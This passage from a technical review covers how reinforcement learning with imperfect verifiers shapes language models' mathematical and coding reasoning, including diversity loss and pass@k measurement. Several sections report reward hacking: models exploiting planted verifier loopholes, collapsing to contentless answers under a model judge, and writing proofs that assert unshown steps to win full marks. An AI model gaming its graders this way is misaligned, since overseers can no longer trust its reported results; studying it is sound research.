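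At least one result fits the theory poorly. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards, for which J is zero, raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about whether the cause is GRPO's clipping, prior exposure to the benchmark or the strength of the starting model. Gains by Qwen models on old benchmarks are therefore poor evidence that a verifier is good enough.

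### Errors a model can learn to produce

The main finding of Gupta and Joshi's survey is that the structure of verifier errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, although they can also lower final accuracy when the number of training steps is fixed. But false positives that depend on a feature the model can learn to produce, such as a format or a phrase, can stop progress or make performance collapse.

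In experiments the survey covers, Egashira and colleagues planted such loopholes in the verifier for simple arithmetic tasks. One reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%, and another held it at 64.3%. A third worked only half the time, and the model did not exploit it. The damage depended on how often the model already produced the rewarded feature and how much advantage that feature brought. Training can reinforce only what appears in rollouts, whether that is a correct solution or an exploited loophole, so a loophole the model never exploits there does no damage.

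Loopholes that nobody planted can have the same effect. In experiments by Li and colleagues that used a model as the judge, five of ten training runs on competition mathematics collapsed, and most of those settled on answers with no content within about 170 steps. Occasional use of a trustworthy verifier may not prevent collapse. In Egashira's experiments, when one was used every ten steps, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing collapse required using one every two steps.

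A model that gives the same empty answer to everything has lost both breadth and accuracy. But the narrowing described in the earlier sections usually came with rising first-try accuracy, so it must have a different cause or involve a subtler kind of error.

### A judge that rewarded convincing proofs

Mathematical proofs are a good place to look for subtler errors, because a proof has no final number to compare with a key. *MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company MiniMax trained its models to write proofs. While developing its M2 models, the company used a single model to grade each proof against a marking scheme. Scores rose for several hundred training steps, but much of the improvement was spurious.

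The team had an independent, stronger judge regrade 30 proofs that had received full marks between steps 200 and 250. It rated 17% of them correct, 50% partly correct and 33% incorrect. *MaxProof*, MiniMax's own article on the project, reports that the share of proofs with a high training score but a low score from an independent judge rose from about 2.9% to 8.0%.

The proofs also became longer and more alike. Their visible length grew from about 3,500 to 10,000 characters, and 70–80% of them came to follow the same template, with numbered steps and a verification section. The share that used one standard opening rose from 10% to 90%. At the hardest point of an argument, the model often asserted that the result could be shown without showing it, and surrounded the gap with correct material. One problem referred to a missing figure of a tile. The model chose the shape that gave a tidy answer,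 and the training judge gave it full marks.

Another case shows how hard it is to audit such judgements. A problem from the 2010 International Mathematical Olympiad asks whether certain moves with coins in six boxes can put an enormous number of coins in the last box. The model answered yes, but its argument rested on an unproved claim. The stronger judge rightly rejected the proof, but then gave the correct answer as no, on the grounds that every move preserves a certain weighted sum modulo 2011. Chen, Zhang and colleagues repeat this claim. The known answer is yes, and the sum is not preserved. A first move that takes the coin from the first box and swaps the next two boxes, which hold one coin each, changes it from 63 to 62. The 17% figure therefore comes from a judge that can also accept plausible but false mathematics. Research problems are even harder to audit because they have no reference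 solution.

For its M3 models, MiniMax replaced the single judge with a pipeline designed to avoid false positives, even if it rejected more correct proofs:

1. Simple rules give zero to proofs that are empty, repetitive or too long.
2. Another model rewrites the rest in a uniform style, removing standard openings and headings.
3. Three differently configured judges score the result, two with a marking scheme and one by looking for errors without it.
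4. The lowest of the three scores becomes the reward.

Three judges that each accept a bad proof 20% of the time would all accept it only 0.8% of the time if their errors were independent. In practice, judges tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading judging models provide only about two independent votes.

The new pipeline appears to have worked. M3 attempted twelve problems from two olympiads, held in 2025 and 2026, using a search procedure that generates, checks and repairs many proofs. The team gave full marks to nine of its submitted proofs, and experts confirmed that all nine were complete and correct. But the team doesn't report a comparison in which only the judge changed, so some of the improvement may come from the newer model or from the search.

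### When verifier errors do little harm

Models do not exploit every persistent loophole. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* studied naturally occurring flaws in MBPP's unit tests in a preregistered experiment, with the main analyses fixed before the data came in. A 1.5-billion-parameter programming model trained for 400 steps on 250 exercises. Five runs used the original tests, about three per exercise, and five used a larger set of about a hundred per exercise.

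The runs with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward. On new exercises, marked with the larger tests, their accuracy was only 0.20 points lower, and the one-sided 95% confidence bound on the drop was 0.75 points. The extra reward therefore came mostly from inflated marking. The original tests did reward some wrong programs, though. An audit of all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger tests found that 48% were wrong. Many of the others exposed faults in the larger tests.

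The model did not learn to produce more of these mistakes. They made up about 15% of rewarded programs at both the start and the end of training, and their share did not grow when training was extended to 800 steps. The exercise with the most wrong programs had 55, all different. Untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs. When a group contained both a correct program and a wrong one that passed, both received the same advantage, so the reward did not favour the wrong one.

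A likely reason for the difference from judging models is that these mistakes don't transfer from one problem to another. A phrase that raises a judging model's score may do so on every problem, and each success reinforces its use on all of them. But a program that mishandles negative numbers passes only where the tests omit them.

The experiment has limits. The models gained only about two points from training, so a loss of 0.75 points would still be more than a third of that gain. The models were also small, and the comparison did not measure how many problems they could solve given hundreds of tries. But two other model families gave similar results on where the false positives occurred and how many were real mistakes.

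Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the same kind of exercise with random verifier errors. When they reversed all the verdicts for 20% of groups, the average reward on validation problems stayed within one point of the result without errors, and at 30% it stayed within about two points. The 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the title overstates how certain the result is.

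Reversing every verdict in a group turns each advantage into its negative. If this happens to a share p of groups, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the correct one, so at p = 20% a useful signal remains, at 60% of its normal size. Reversing 10% of verdicts on individual rollouts did more harm, lowering the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, compared with 0.891 when the errors affected whole groups.

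Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with judging models that predicted whether each program would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, both well above the untrained model's 0.487. Each result comes from one run. The random errors in the main experiment change every time a problem comes up, so that experiment is weak evidence about a judge that makes the same mistakes on every attempt.

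### How verifier errors could reduce breadth

Imperfect verifiers might teach plausible answers by rejecting unusual correct ones. Suppose the verifier in the previous section's example always accepts the favourite correct method but rejects the rare one half the time. With the same drift penalty, the best possible policy uses the rare method 4% of the time instead of 24%. Without a penalty, the best policy never uses the rare method. A better optimiser can't fix this, because the favourite method now earns a higher average reward than the rare one.

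Some evidence supports parts of this account. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. They also describe a model that learned to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected correct answers in English. So models move away from correct answers that a verifier rejects. But none of these studies measured whether verifiers reject rare methods more often than familiar ones. A checker that sees only the final answer can't reject a method directly, although it may reject the form of the answer that method gives. The account better fits judges that read the whole solution.

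Strict judging could make the problem worse. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a system that accepts a proof only if it passes all eight independent checks, because errors in hard proofs are often plausible and intricate. Requiring a proof to pass every check magnifies any bias against unfamiliar proofs. As a hypothetical example, if each check passes a familiar correct proof 97% of the time and an unfamiliar correct one 80% of the time, the familiar proof would pass all eight 78% of the time and the unfamiliar one 17% of the time.

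MiniMax's results offer some evidence of such a drawback. On three fairly routine olympiad problems, M3's proofs were correct but relied on exhaustive case analysis and missed the underlying structure. Chen, Zhang and colleagues attribute this defensive style to the strict reward, but they did not compare it with the same model's style under a more lenient judge. The lenient judge used for M2 had also led to uniformity, in the form of templates.

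False positives are a second way that imperfect verifiers teach plausible answers. A checker that looks only at the final answer rewards a lucky guess as much as a sound derivation. If a model reaches the correct answer to a hard problem by guessing in 5% of rollouts and by deriving it in 1%, ordinary training strengthens guessing faster because it is rewarded more often. The same checker also gives guessing a higher expected reward than admitting failure.

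*Curing “Miracle Steps” in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) comes closest to testing this. The experiment trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model for 200 steps with rewards for correct final answers, and another copy with rewards for sound reasoning. For the second copy, a separate model scored each solution from 0 to 10 against a rubric for that problem. With 1,024 tries, the first copy found a correct and soundly reasoned solution to 26.7% of AIME 2024 problems, and the second to 62.6%. Solutions that reached the right answer without a valid derivation fell by 71%.

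Changing only the reward made a large difference in problem coverage, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of false positives. The rubrics came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, and their scores from 0 to 10 give partial credit, so the stronger model's help or the partial credit may explain some of the gain. The comparison also has no figure for the base model, so it can't show whether answer-only training reduced coverage or just failed to increase it.

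The most direct evidence of lost coverage comes from answer keys with systematic errors. In an experiment by Zhu and Kang, summarised by Gupta and Joshi, the wrong answers in the key were the model's own mistakes. Training on this key lowered pass@k below the base model's for every k above 1. In Plesner's experiments, where the errors were random, reversing 40% of groups lowered the best pass@1 from 0.814 to 0.756, but pass@16 matched the result without errors. The model became less reliable but still solved as many problems within sixteen tries, though sixteen tries is a weak test of coverage.

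Some developers train models without an answer key by rewarding agreement with the model's own most common answer. A correct answer that the model rarely gives therefore counts as wrong. In one study of Qwen models that Gupta and Joshi cite, the most common answer was wrong on 73% of AIME 2024 questions. Another study in the survey examined self-generated rewards more broadly, across three models. The models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve 0.7%, while their accuracy on the first try stayed level or rose.

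## Whether pass@k measures reasoning or lucky answers

Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. The chance that at least one of 1,024 such guesses is right is 1 − 0.999^1,024, or about 64%. A program that picked numbers at random would "solve" about 19 of the 30 problems at the largest k Yue and colleagues used.

Guessing could even make the curves cross. Suppose neither model can solve a problem, and the base model spreads its answers evenly over all thousand numbers. It has a 64% chance of giving the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries. If training has moved 99% of the trained model's answers to one wrong number and left the rest evenly spread, its chance is about 1%. The base model scores higher only because its guesses are more varied. Real models don't guess this evenly, but a flawed derivation often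 ends in a plausible number, which can be right more often than one time in a thousand.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes replacing pass@k with Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of a model's rollouts are correct. Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, with weight k(1 − τ)^(k − 1). At k = 1,024, over 99% of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.5%, where guesses count most. A higher threshold removes the guesses, but it also removes the sound solutions that a model rarely finds, which are the subject of the dispute. Distinguishing those solutions from guesses requires reading the model's reasoning.

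### Counting only sound reasoning

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) count a rollout as a success only if both its answer and its chain of thought are correct. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, uses the same formula as pass@k but replaces the number of rollouts with correct answers with the number that meet this stricter standard.

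They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which DAPO's developers trained from it. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged each chain of thought three times, and they plotted results for solutions that passed at least one, at least two or all three checks. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model and sometimes overtook it, as in Yue's study. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The difference was less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model found sound solutions within a few tries. Training brought no improvement on Minerva.

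In one of their examples, a wrong derivation can earn full marks. The task is to find the greatest number below the squared diagonal BD² of every rhombus centred at the origin with its corners on a certain hyperbola. The base model assumed the rhombus was a square, which would give 960. It then put the wrong point on the curve, which halved the result to 480, the correct answer.

The judge is the weak part of this method. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand and call it relatively robust, but not infallible. The more tries a model gets, the more likely the judge is to pass at least one badly reasoned solution. If a model reaches the right answer through bad reasoning 20 times in 1,024 tries, and the judge wrongly passes 5% of such solutions, it has a 64% chance of passing at least one. The judge may also wrongly reject more of the base model's solutions, because its instructions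 list missing steps as an error and base models often write tersely. Asking the same judge three times helps only with mistakes that it doesn't repeat.

Wen and colleagues also offer a theorem. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning ends in a right answer, β the chance that unsound reasoning does, and p the share of rollouts with sound reasoning. In large groups, GRPO gives sound rollouts an average advantage of

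(1 − p)(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever α exceeds β, so training should make sound reasoning more common. But the theorem concerns the total share of sound reasoning. A model could satisfy it by repeating one sound method more often while losing a rarer one, so the result is compatible with narrowing.

The average improvement is uneven. When the team repeated the DAPO training, after 180 steps the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) found that RLVR made the steps of solutions to grade-school problems more consistent with each other, but notes that this does not make the whole argument valid. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*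 (2026) reports that on 17 tasks the written reasoning became less sufficient to support the answer after RLVR. On a matrix puzzle, for example, the model could become more accurate through shortcuts while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

### Checking by hand

Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection about guessing, so they read some solutions themselves. Among GSM8K problems that each model solved in fewer than 5% of its tries, the base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the hardest visual problems, both models had at least one for 7 of 8 problems.

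For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that were easy to guess. They had the base model answer without any reasoning and dropped every problem it got right occasionally, but less than 5% of the time. On the remaining 18 problems, the two models' curves showed a similar trend to before. Among the hardest of these, the base model had valid reasoning for 5 of 6 problems, excluding one ambiguous case, and the trained model for 4 of 6.

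These checks matter because one valid solution is enough to show that a model can solve a problem, even if its other correct answers are lucky. But six problems are very few, and human readers miss errors too. Yue and colleagues print two base-model solutions as correct, but one of them adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then calculates 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the final answer of 73 is right.

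That solution uses a sound method, so it is fair evidence that the model can find the method, but a judge looking for calculation errors should reject it. The two studies may disagree partly because they applied different standards. They also tested different models, since Yue's hand checks in mathematics used a 7-billion-parameter model with a simpler training recipe. It is therefore still unclear how much of the base model's lead at large k on competition problems with numerical answers comes from reasoning rather than lucky answers.

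### Programs and formal proofs

As described earlier, the curves also crossed in programming, where luck is an unlikely explanation. Yue and colleagues saw the same trend with DeepCoder-14B, a stronger programming model, on 279 LiveCodeBench problems. However, Wen and colleagues cite AceReason's developers, who found that their model stayed ahead of its base model on a later version of LiveCodeBench. Those developers suspected that the base model was guessing, but a lasting lead in programming is better read as a real gain.

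Formal proofs are a stricter test, because the proof checker Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT with GRPO on about 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each. On 200 other theorems, training clearly raised the success rate with 1 to 16 attempts. The gain shrank with more attempts, and at large numbers, up to 512, the trained model did worse than the original, which lucky answers cannot explain.

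To find the cause, He and colleagues ranked the correct proofs of each theorem by how likely the original model was to write them, then checked which had become more likely after training. GRPO usually raised the probability of the most likely proofs and almost never that of the least likely. The researchers call this rank bias and attribute it to the optimiser, not the GRPO objective. This explanation fits the earlier account of why training favours the method a model already uses most.

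Their remedy, the unlikeliness reward, pays a little less for proofs that the model already finds likely. With G attempts ranked from 0 for the likeliest to G − 1 for the least likely, a correct proof earns

1 − 0.25 × (G − rank) / G

and a wrong one still earns 0. Suppose two of 32 proofs are correct, one the likeliest of the group and the other the least likely. Ordinary GRPO gives each an advantage of 3.87. With the new reward, the likely proof gets 3.27 and the unlikely one 4.40. If nearly all 32 are correct, the likeliest gets a negative advantage, so training actively makes it less common.

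Training on each batch of proofs more than once also helped. The first pass tends to push likely proofs to the clipping limit, so later passes act on the rarer ones. During training, the model solved 7,860 of the 9,600 theorems with ordinary GRPO and 8,065 with both changes. The original model would have solved 7,707. In a larger run, the revised method solved 88.8% of the held-out theorems within 128 tries, compared with 83.1% for the original model. The revised method also used a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, but a control run with only that change merely prevented the decline.

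DeepSeek's own version of the prover, trained with reinforcement learning, also beat the original with 128 tries, scoring 87.5%. DeepSeek has not released its training set, so some of the test theorems may have been in it. The lead was smaller on miniF2F, a standard benchmark, at 51.2% to 49.2%. So even with GRPO, the original model does not always overtake the trained one, at least up to 128 tries. All these provers write short proofs without a long chain of thought, and He and colleagues caution that reasoning models may behave differently.

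### Remembered answers

A wrong derivation can also end in the right answer because the model has seen the answer before. In another of Wen's examples, the base model had to count certain colourings of an octagon. For two, three and four blue corners, it got 20, 40 and 46, while the correct counts are 28, 56 and 22. Both sets add up to 106, so the final answer was right. On a geometry problem, it used a wrong formula, skipped the calculation and still gave the correct answer, 104. In both cases, the model may have been lucky or may have remembered the answer.

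In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models had memorized problems by giving them the first 60% of each one and asking for the rest. The table shows how often the models reproduced the rest exactly.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
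| Minerva | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen models had evidently seen many of the older competition problems. This could inflate a base model's coverage, because a remembered answer needs to appear only once in a thousand tries. If RLVR then makes such answers rarer, pass@k falls even if the model reasons as well as before. But contamination can't explain every case where the base model overtakes the RLVR-trained model as k grows. The base models also had broader coverage on Minerva, where there is almost no sign of memorisation, and LLaMA models showed the same pattern as Qwen.

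Memorization may also inflate the gains from training. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards that carried little or no information about correctness, including the random rewards described in the previous section. Rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 24.1 points, five points less than correct rewards did. Rewarding any answer in a box raised it by 13.8 points. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the model, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the others changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

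Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to GRPO's clipping, which can favour habits a model already has. One such habit is writing Python code without running it, which the model initially did in 65% of its answers. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training raised the share of answers with code above 90%. But if each kind of answer kept its accuracy, switching entirely to code would raise the total only from 49.4% to 60.9%, about half the gain from random rewards, so something else must have improved too. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that much of the apparent gain only brought the model up to the accuracy it already had without the official chat template.

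Memorisation is not the whole explanation either. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of task, although the model almost never wrote code. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave random rewards to an OLMo model whose prompts contained a mathematics instruction followed by meaningless tokens. Its accuracy on newly generated arithmetic problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The best run exaggerates the typical effect, but the gain cannot have come from memorised answers because the problems were new.

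These results weaken claims on both sides that rest on Qwen models and old benchmarks. Correct rewards have a clearer advantage on new problems. When Wu, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on randomly generated calculations, correct rewards raised its performance above the untrained model's best of 16 tries, while random rewards brought no reliable gain. The correct rewards gave partial credit for near misses, though, and 16 tries are too few to establish the limit of what the untrained model can solve.

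### Temperature and the number of tries

The sampling settings also affect pass@k. Yue and colleagues chose a temperature of 0.6 because the base model's performance dropped at temperatures above 1.0, while the trained model's stayed fairly stable. A temperature below 1 makes unlikely tokens even less likely, and the top-p limit of 0.95 can then exclude them.

These sampling settings can make a modest change in probability look like a lost solution. Suppose a solution depends on a choice between two tokens, and the base model picks the less likely one 20% of the time. At temperature 0.6, that token's probability falls to 9%, so the base model will still find the solution in many tries. If training halves the original probability to 10%, the same temperature reduces it to 2.5%. The other token then has 97.5% of the probability, which exceeds the top-p limit, so the model never picks the rarer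 one. The solution would count as lost in pass@k at every k, although the trained model still gives the rarer token a 10% probability before temperature and top-p are applied.

Yue's test with matched entropy partly addresses this problem, and the base model stayed ahead in it. On AMC 2023, for instance, the trained model's temperature was 0.9, high enough for the 10% option in the example to survive the top-p cut. A fairer comparison would give each model its best temperature at each k and remove the top-p cut.

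A pass@k curve is also least certain at its largest k. Yue and colleagues usually sampled exactly as many tries as the largest k, so the last point shows only whether one set of tries contained a success for each problem. The same is true of He's result at 512 tries. Zhou argues for reporting the whole curve together with pass@1.

The crossing of the pass@k curves on formal proofs is the best evidence that ordinary GRPO can reduce how many problems a model solves in many tries, because a lucky guess or a remembered final answer can't pass Lean's proof check. The AIME curves are much weaker evidence because we can't tell from them how many of its extra problems the base model solved by reasoning.

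## Whether distinct methods disappear, and where in the reasoning

Pass@k doesn't measure whether a model still has several ways to solve a problem. On tasks where a program can distinguish one correct solution from another, ordinary RLVR usually makes the model's correct solutions more alike, and much of the change happens in the opening step. It is less clear how much this harms the model.

### Counting different correct answers

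ModeBench, the benchmark from d'Aliberti and colleagues, has five types of task.

| Task | What the model must produce | What makes two answers different | Known modes per problem (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Colours for the blank points of a partly coloured network | The colours | 6.3 |
| Countdown | An expression that reaches a target using each given number once | The calculation, ignoring the order of terms in sums and products | 4.5 |
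| Python factors | A one-line function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers, other than 1 and the number itself | The list of divisors | 229 |
| MathIR | A sequence of operations that solves a linear equation | The intermediate equations | 5.0 |
| PantryPlan | A choice of ingredients that meets nutritional limits | The set of ingredients | 18.2 |

The prompts ask for a final answer without explanation. The results therefore concern variety in answers and short procedures, not in chains of thought.

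d'Aliberti and colleagues call their main measure, the probability that two correct answers differ in mode, pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD). Suppose all eight rollouts are correct, seven with one colouring and the eighth with another. Eight answers form 28 pairs, and 7 of those pairs differ, so PCMD is 0.25. The effective number of modes is 1 / (1 − PCMD), or 1.33 in this case. Two equally common modes would give exactly 2.

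d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on each type of task separately, with GRPO, Dr. GRPO and MaxRL, a variant that gives successes more weight when they are rare. They ran each combination five times. PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of algorithm and task. Before training, the model found more than one mode for 73 of the 128 Python test problems. After Dr. GRPO, it did so for as few as 22.

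Small samples don't explain the fall in PCMD. When the team drew 64 new answers per problem on graph colouring and PantryPlan, PCMD had still dropped in all 30 Dr. GRPO runs, across three models.

The size of the fall is harder to generalise, because the training recipe was fragile. Each update used a single problem, compared with 128 in Yue and colleagues' experiments. On the Python task, a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained with Dr. GRPO ended up giving the same answer every time it saw a given problem. During that training, the answers in 98.5% of its groups were either all right or all wrong, which left the model nothing to learn from in those groups.

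### Rehearsing every method equally

d'Aliberti and colleagues keep rare methods in training by storing them, so that their survival doesn't depend on new rollouts. When a new mode first turns up during training, the program saves one example, up to 16 modes per problem. Each later update includes a little imitation training on the saved examples for one problem, with equal weight for each mode however often the model has found it. Re:Max adds this replay to MaxRL, and Re:Dr adds it to Dr. GRPO. The table shows the average change from adding replay.

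| Model | Re:Dr, pass@8 (points) | Re:Dr, PCMD | Re:Max, pass@8 (points) | Re:Max, PCMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +33.7 | +0.29 | +30.7 | +0.30 |
| Falcon3-1B | +44.2 | +0.27 | +13.3 | +0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +27.9 | +0.13 | +15.4 | +0.09 |

Much of this benefit comes from storing any correct solution at all. When the team stored only the first correct solution to each problem, the smallest model still got 58% of Re:Dr's gain in PCMD and about three-quarters of its gain in pass@8. Replay seems to have stabilized runs that were otherwise breaking down, as well as balancing the methods.

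A penalty for drifting from the base model sometimes did better than Re:Dr. On PantryPlan, the untrained 0.5-billion-parameter model had a PCMD of 0.91. After training with a strong penalty, it had a PCMD of 0.93 and a pass@8 of 82.5%, compared with 0.56 and 79.7% for Re:Dr. On MathIR, the same penalty limited pass@8 to 20.7%, while Re:Dr reached 81.6%. The penalty can preserve only the variety a model starts with, whereas replay can preserve methods that the model discovers during training.

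Replay also helped on ordinary mathematics benchmarks, where the verifier checks only the final answer and so stores one solution per problem. On OlympiadBench, Dr. GRPO lowered pass@32 from 62.8% to 54.6%, and Re:Dr brought it back to 62.0%. MaxRL avoided most of the loss even without replay. On AMC 2023, pass@32 was 87.5% for the base model, 76.7% after Dr. GRPO and 85.0% after MaxRL, with or without replay. The MaxRL figures, which come from a single run, suggest that some of the coverage loss in earlier experiments depends on how an algorithm weights rare successes.

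### Frontier models give the same answer again and again

d'Aliberti and colleagues also gave the tasks to seven leading commercial and open models, with eight answers per problem and no further training. The table averages 13 combinations of task and difficulty.

| Model | PCMD | Effective modes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.32 | 1.47 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.30 | 1.43 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26 | 1.36 |
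| Grok 4.3 | 0.24 | 1.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.23 | 1.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.14 | 1.17 |

The averages don't show the large differences between tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol had a PCMD of 0 on the harder MathIR problems and between 0.39 and 0.53 on PantryPlan.

Sampling more answers adds few different solutions. On the graph-colouring problems, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 1.16 different colourings in eight answers and 1.72 in a test with 512 answers per problem. On Python problems of the same difficulty, 512 answers contained an average of 1.34 different lists of divisors, out of about 355 possible.

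None of the seven models has a base-model result to compare with, so the repetition could have come from pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, distillation or training on human preferences rather than from RLVR. A model may also repeat itself because it works methodically. If it fills in the blank points in order and always tries colour 1 first, it will return the same colouring every time, even if it could easily find the others. The prompts asked for one answer and gave no reason to vary it.

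The test conditions also affected the results. Turning off explicit reasoning raised PCMD from 0.15 to 0.36 for Grok 4.3 and from 0.29 to 0.43 for Kimi K3, but lowered it from 0.23 to 0.15 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The MathIR prompts included guidance about the order of operations, and without it, eight correct answers from GPT-5.6 Sol contained nearly one more mode. Combining answers from two models also increased variety. For all 21 pairs of models, four answers from each contained more modes than eight answers from one of the two did on average.

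### Failing to start, or failing to finish

A model can lose a method because it no longer starts that way, or because it starts and then goes wrong. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, separated these two failures using Countdown, where a solver can list every solution, including those a model never finds. With the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, for example, both 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 and 4 × 9 − 7 − 5 work. Zhou and Li sort solutions by their first number and operation, which they call the entrance. These two solutions share the entrance "4 ×". The chance of solving a problem through a given entrance is then

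chance of choosing the entrance × chance of finishing correctly from it

They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, an older algorithm that uses a second network instead of GRPO's group comparison. At several points in training, they sampled 320 attempts at each of 150 test problems.

| Stage of training | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) | Solution coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1 | 22.8 | 9.7 |
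| Step 50 | 5.1 | 59.6 | 33.7 |
| Step 150 | 32.3 | 45.7 | 15.2 |
| Step 275 | 28.5 | 38.5 | 11.1 |

Solution coverage fell by two-thirds between training steps 50 and 275. Zhou and Li measure the fall from step 50 because fewer than 3% of the base model's outputs had a valid format. The experiment therefore shows narrowing within a training run, but not that the trained model ended up narrower than the base model.

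The clearest evidence comes from 58 problems that the model solved at both step 50 and step 275. Its accuracy on these rose from 11.7% to 73.7%, so 320 attempts produced about 236 correct answers per problem instead of 37. Yet those answers covered 28.6% of the possible solutions, down from 56.4%. The model solved another 33 problems at step 50 but not at step 275, even with 2,048 attempts at each. This loss is harder to interpret because the later model never answered these problems in a readable format in the 320-attempt test.

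Another developer's public GRPO run showed a similar pattern. Pass@1 rose from 12.1% to 42.9%, while solution coverage fell from 46.7% to 26.8%.

To find where the change happened, Zhou and Li used a solver to write valid solutions and measured how likely each token was under an early and a late version of the model. In the PPO run, tokens before the first operation became about 90 times less likely on average, while later tokens became only about 1.3 times less likely. Because openings are short, they account for only about three-quarters of the total fall in log-probability. The GRPO run had a similar imbalance. The models did not write these solutions, so some of the fall may reflect the solver's wording rather than its choice of method.

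Zhou and Li tested this more directly by giving the model the start of an attempt, such as "Let me try: 4 *", and letting it continue. The final PPO model completed a valid solution from the supplied opening in 21.2% of attempts, compared with 1.8% when it had to choose its own opening. Choosing the remaining steps at random would succeed about 7% of the time.

The twelvefold difference probably exaggerates the effect. In the version of the test that supplied no opening, the model solved only 6.0% of attempts by any method, far below its usual 28.5%, so the altered prompt itself seems to have lowered its success rate. In the GRPO run, where the model kept its usual accuracy without a supplied opening, the corresponding rise was from 10.4% to 18.8%. Supplying an opening in that run also lowered overall success from 43.4% to 35.4%, so the model's own openings were better on average than the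 ones it was given.

Even so, the model could still finish solutions that it no longer started. Zhou and Li found 28 entrances that the PPO model had used regularly at step 50 but never used in 320 attempts at step 275. When given these entrances at step 275, it completed 52.9% of attempts, compared with 47.5% at step 50, a difference within the margin of error. It completed only 8.7% of attempts from a broader set of 276 entrances that it never chose.

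### Recovering methods after training

If the later steps still work, changing how the model starts should recover some variety without retraining. Zhou and Li tried several ways of doing this on 100 problems, with 64 attempts each.

| Change to the final PPO model | Pass@1 (%) | Solution coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8 | 11.1 |
| Ask for a different valid method | 28.2 | 12.5 |
| Raise the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 | 26.4 | 12.7 |
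| Weight interpolation | 30.5 | 15.2 |
| Take half the attempts from step 50 | 16.1 | 21.1 |

Weight interpolation blends the parameters of two versions of a model. Zhou and Li set layers 20 to 28 to the midpoint of their values at steps 50 and 275. This raised coverage by 37% in relative terms, and the small rise in accuracy was within the margin of error. The method needs a saved copy of an earlier model but no further training. Zhou and Li credit the gain to recovered openings, although their main comparison measures only coverage and accuracy. Sampling from both versions recovered more methods but greatly reduced accuracy, because the earlier model is usually wrong.

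Most of the lost variety did not return. Spreading attempts evenly over every entrance that can lead to a solution also raised coverage by 7.7 points for the same number of tokens, but this requires a solver that can identify those entrances in advance.

### Ordinary mathematics and other ways of training

In ordinary mathematics, nobody can list every solution to a problem, so Zhou and Li used the first calculation in each response as a proxy for how the solution starts. One grade-school problem in their tests was to find how many cookies a man baked last year, given how many he has left this year. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model worked backwards from the final number in 10 of its 59 correct attempts. The version that SimpleRLZoo trained with RLVR could also solve the problem, but it never used this easy method in 64 attempts, 53 of which began by setting up the same equation.

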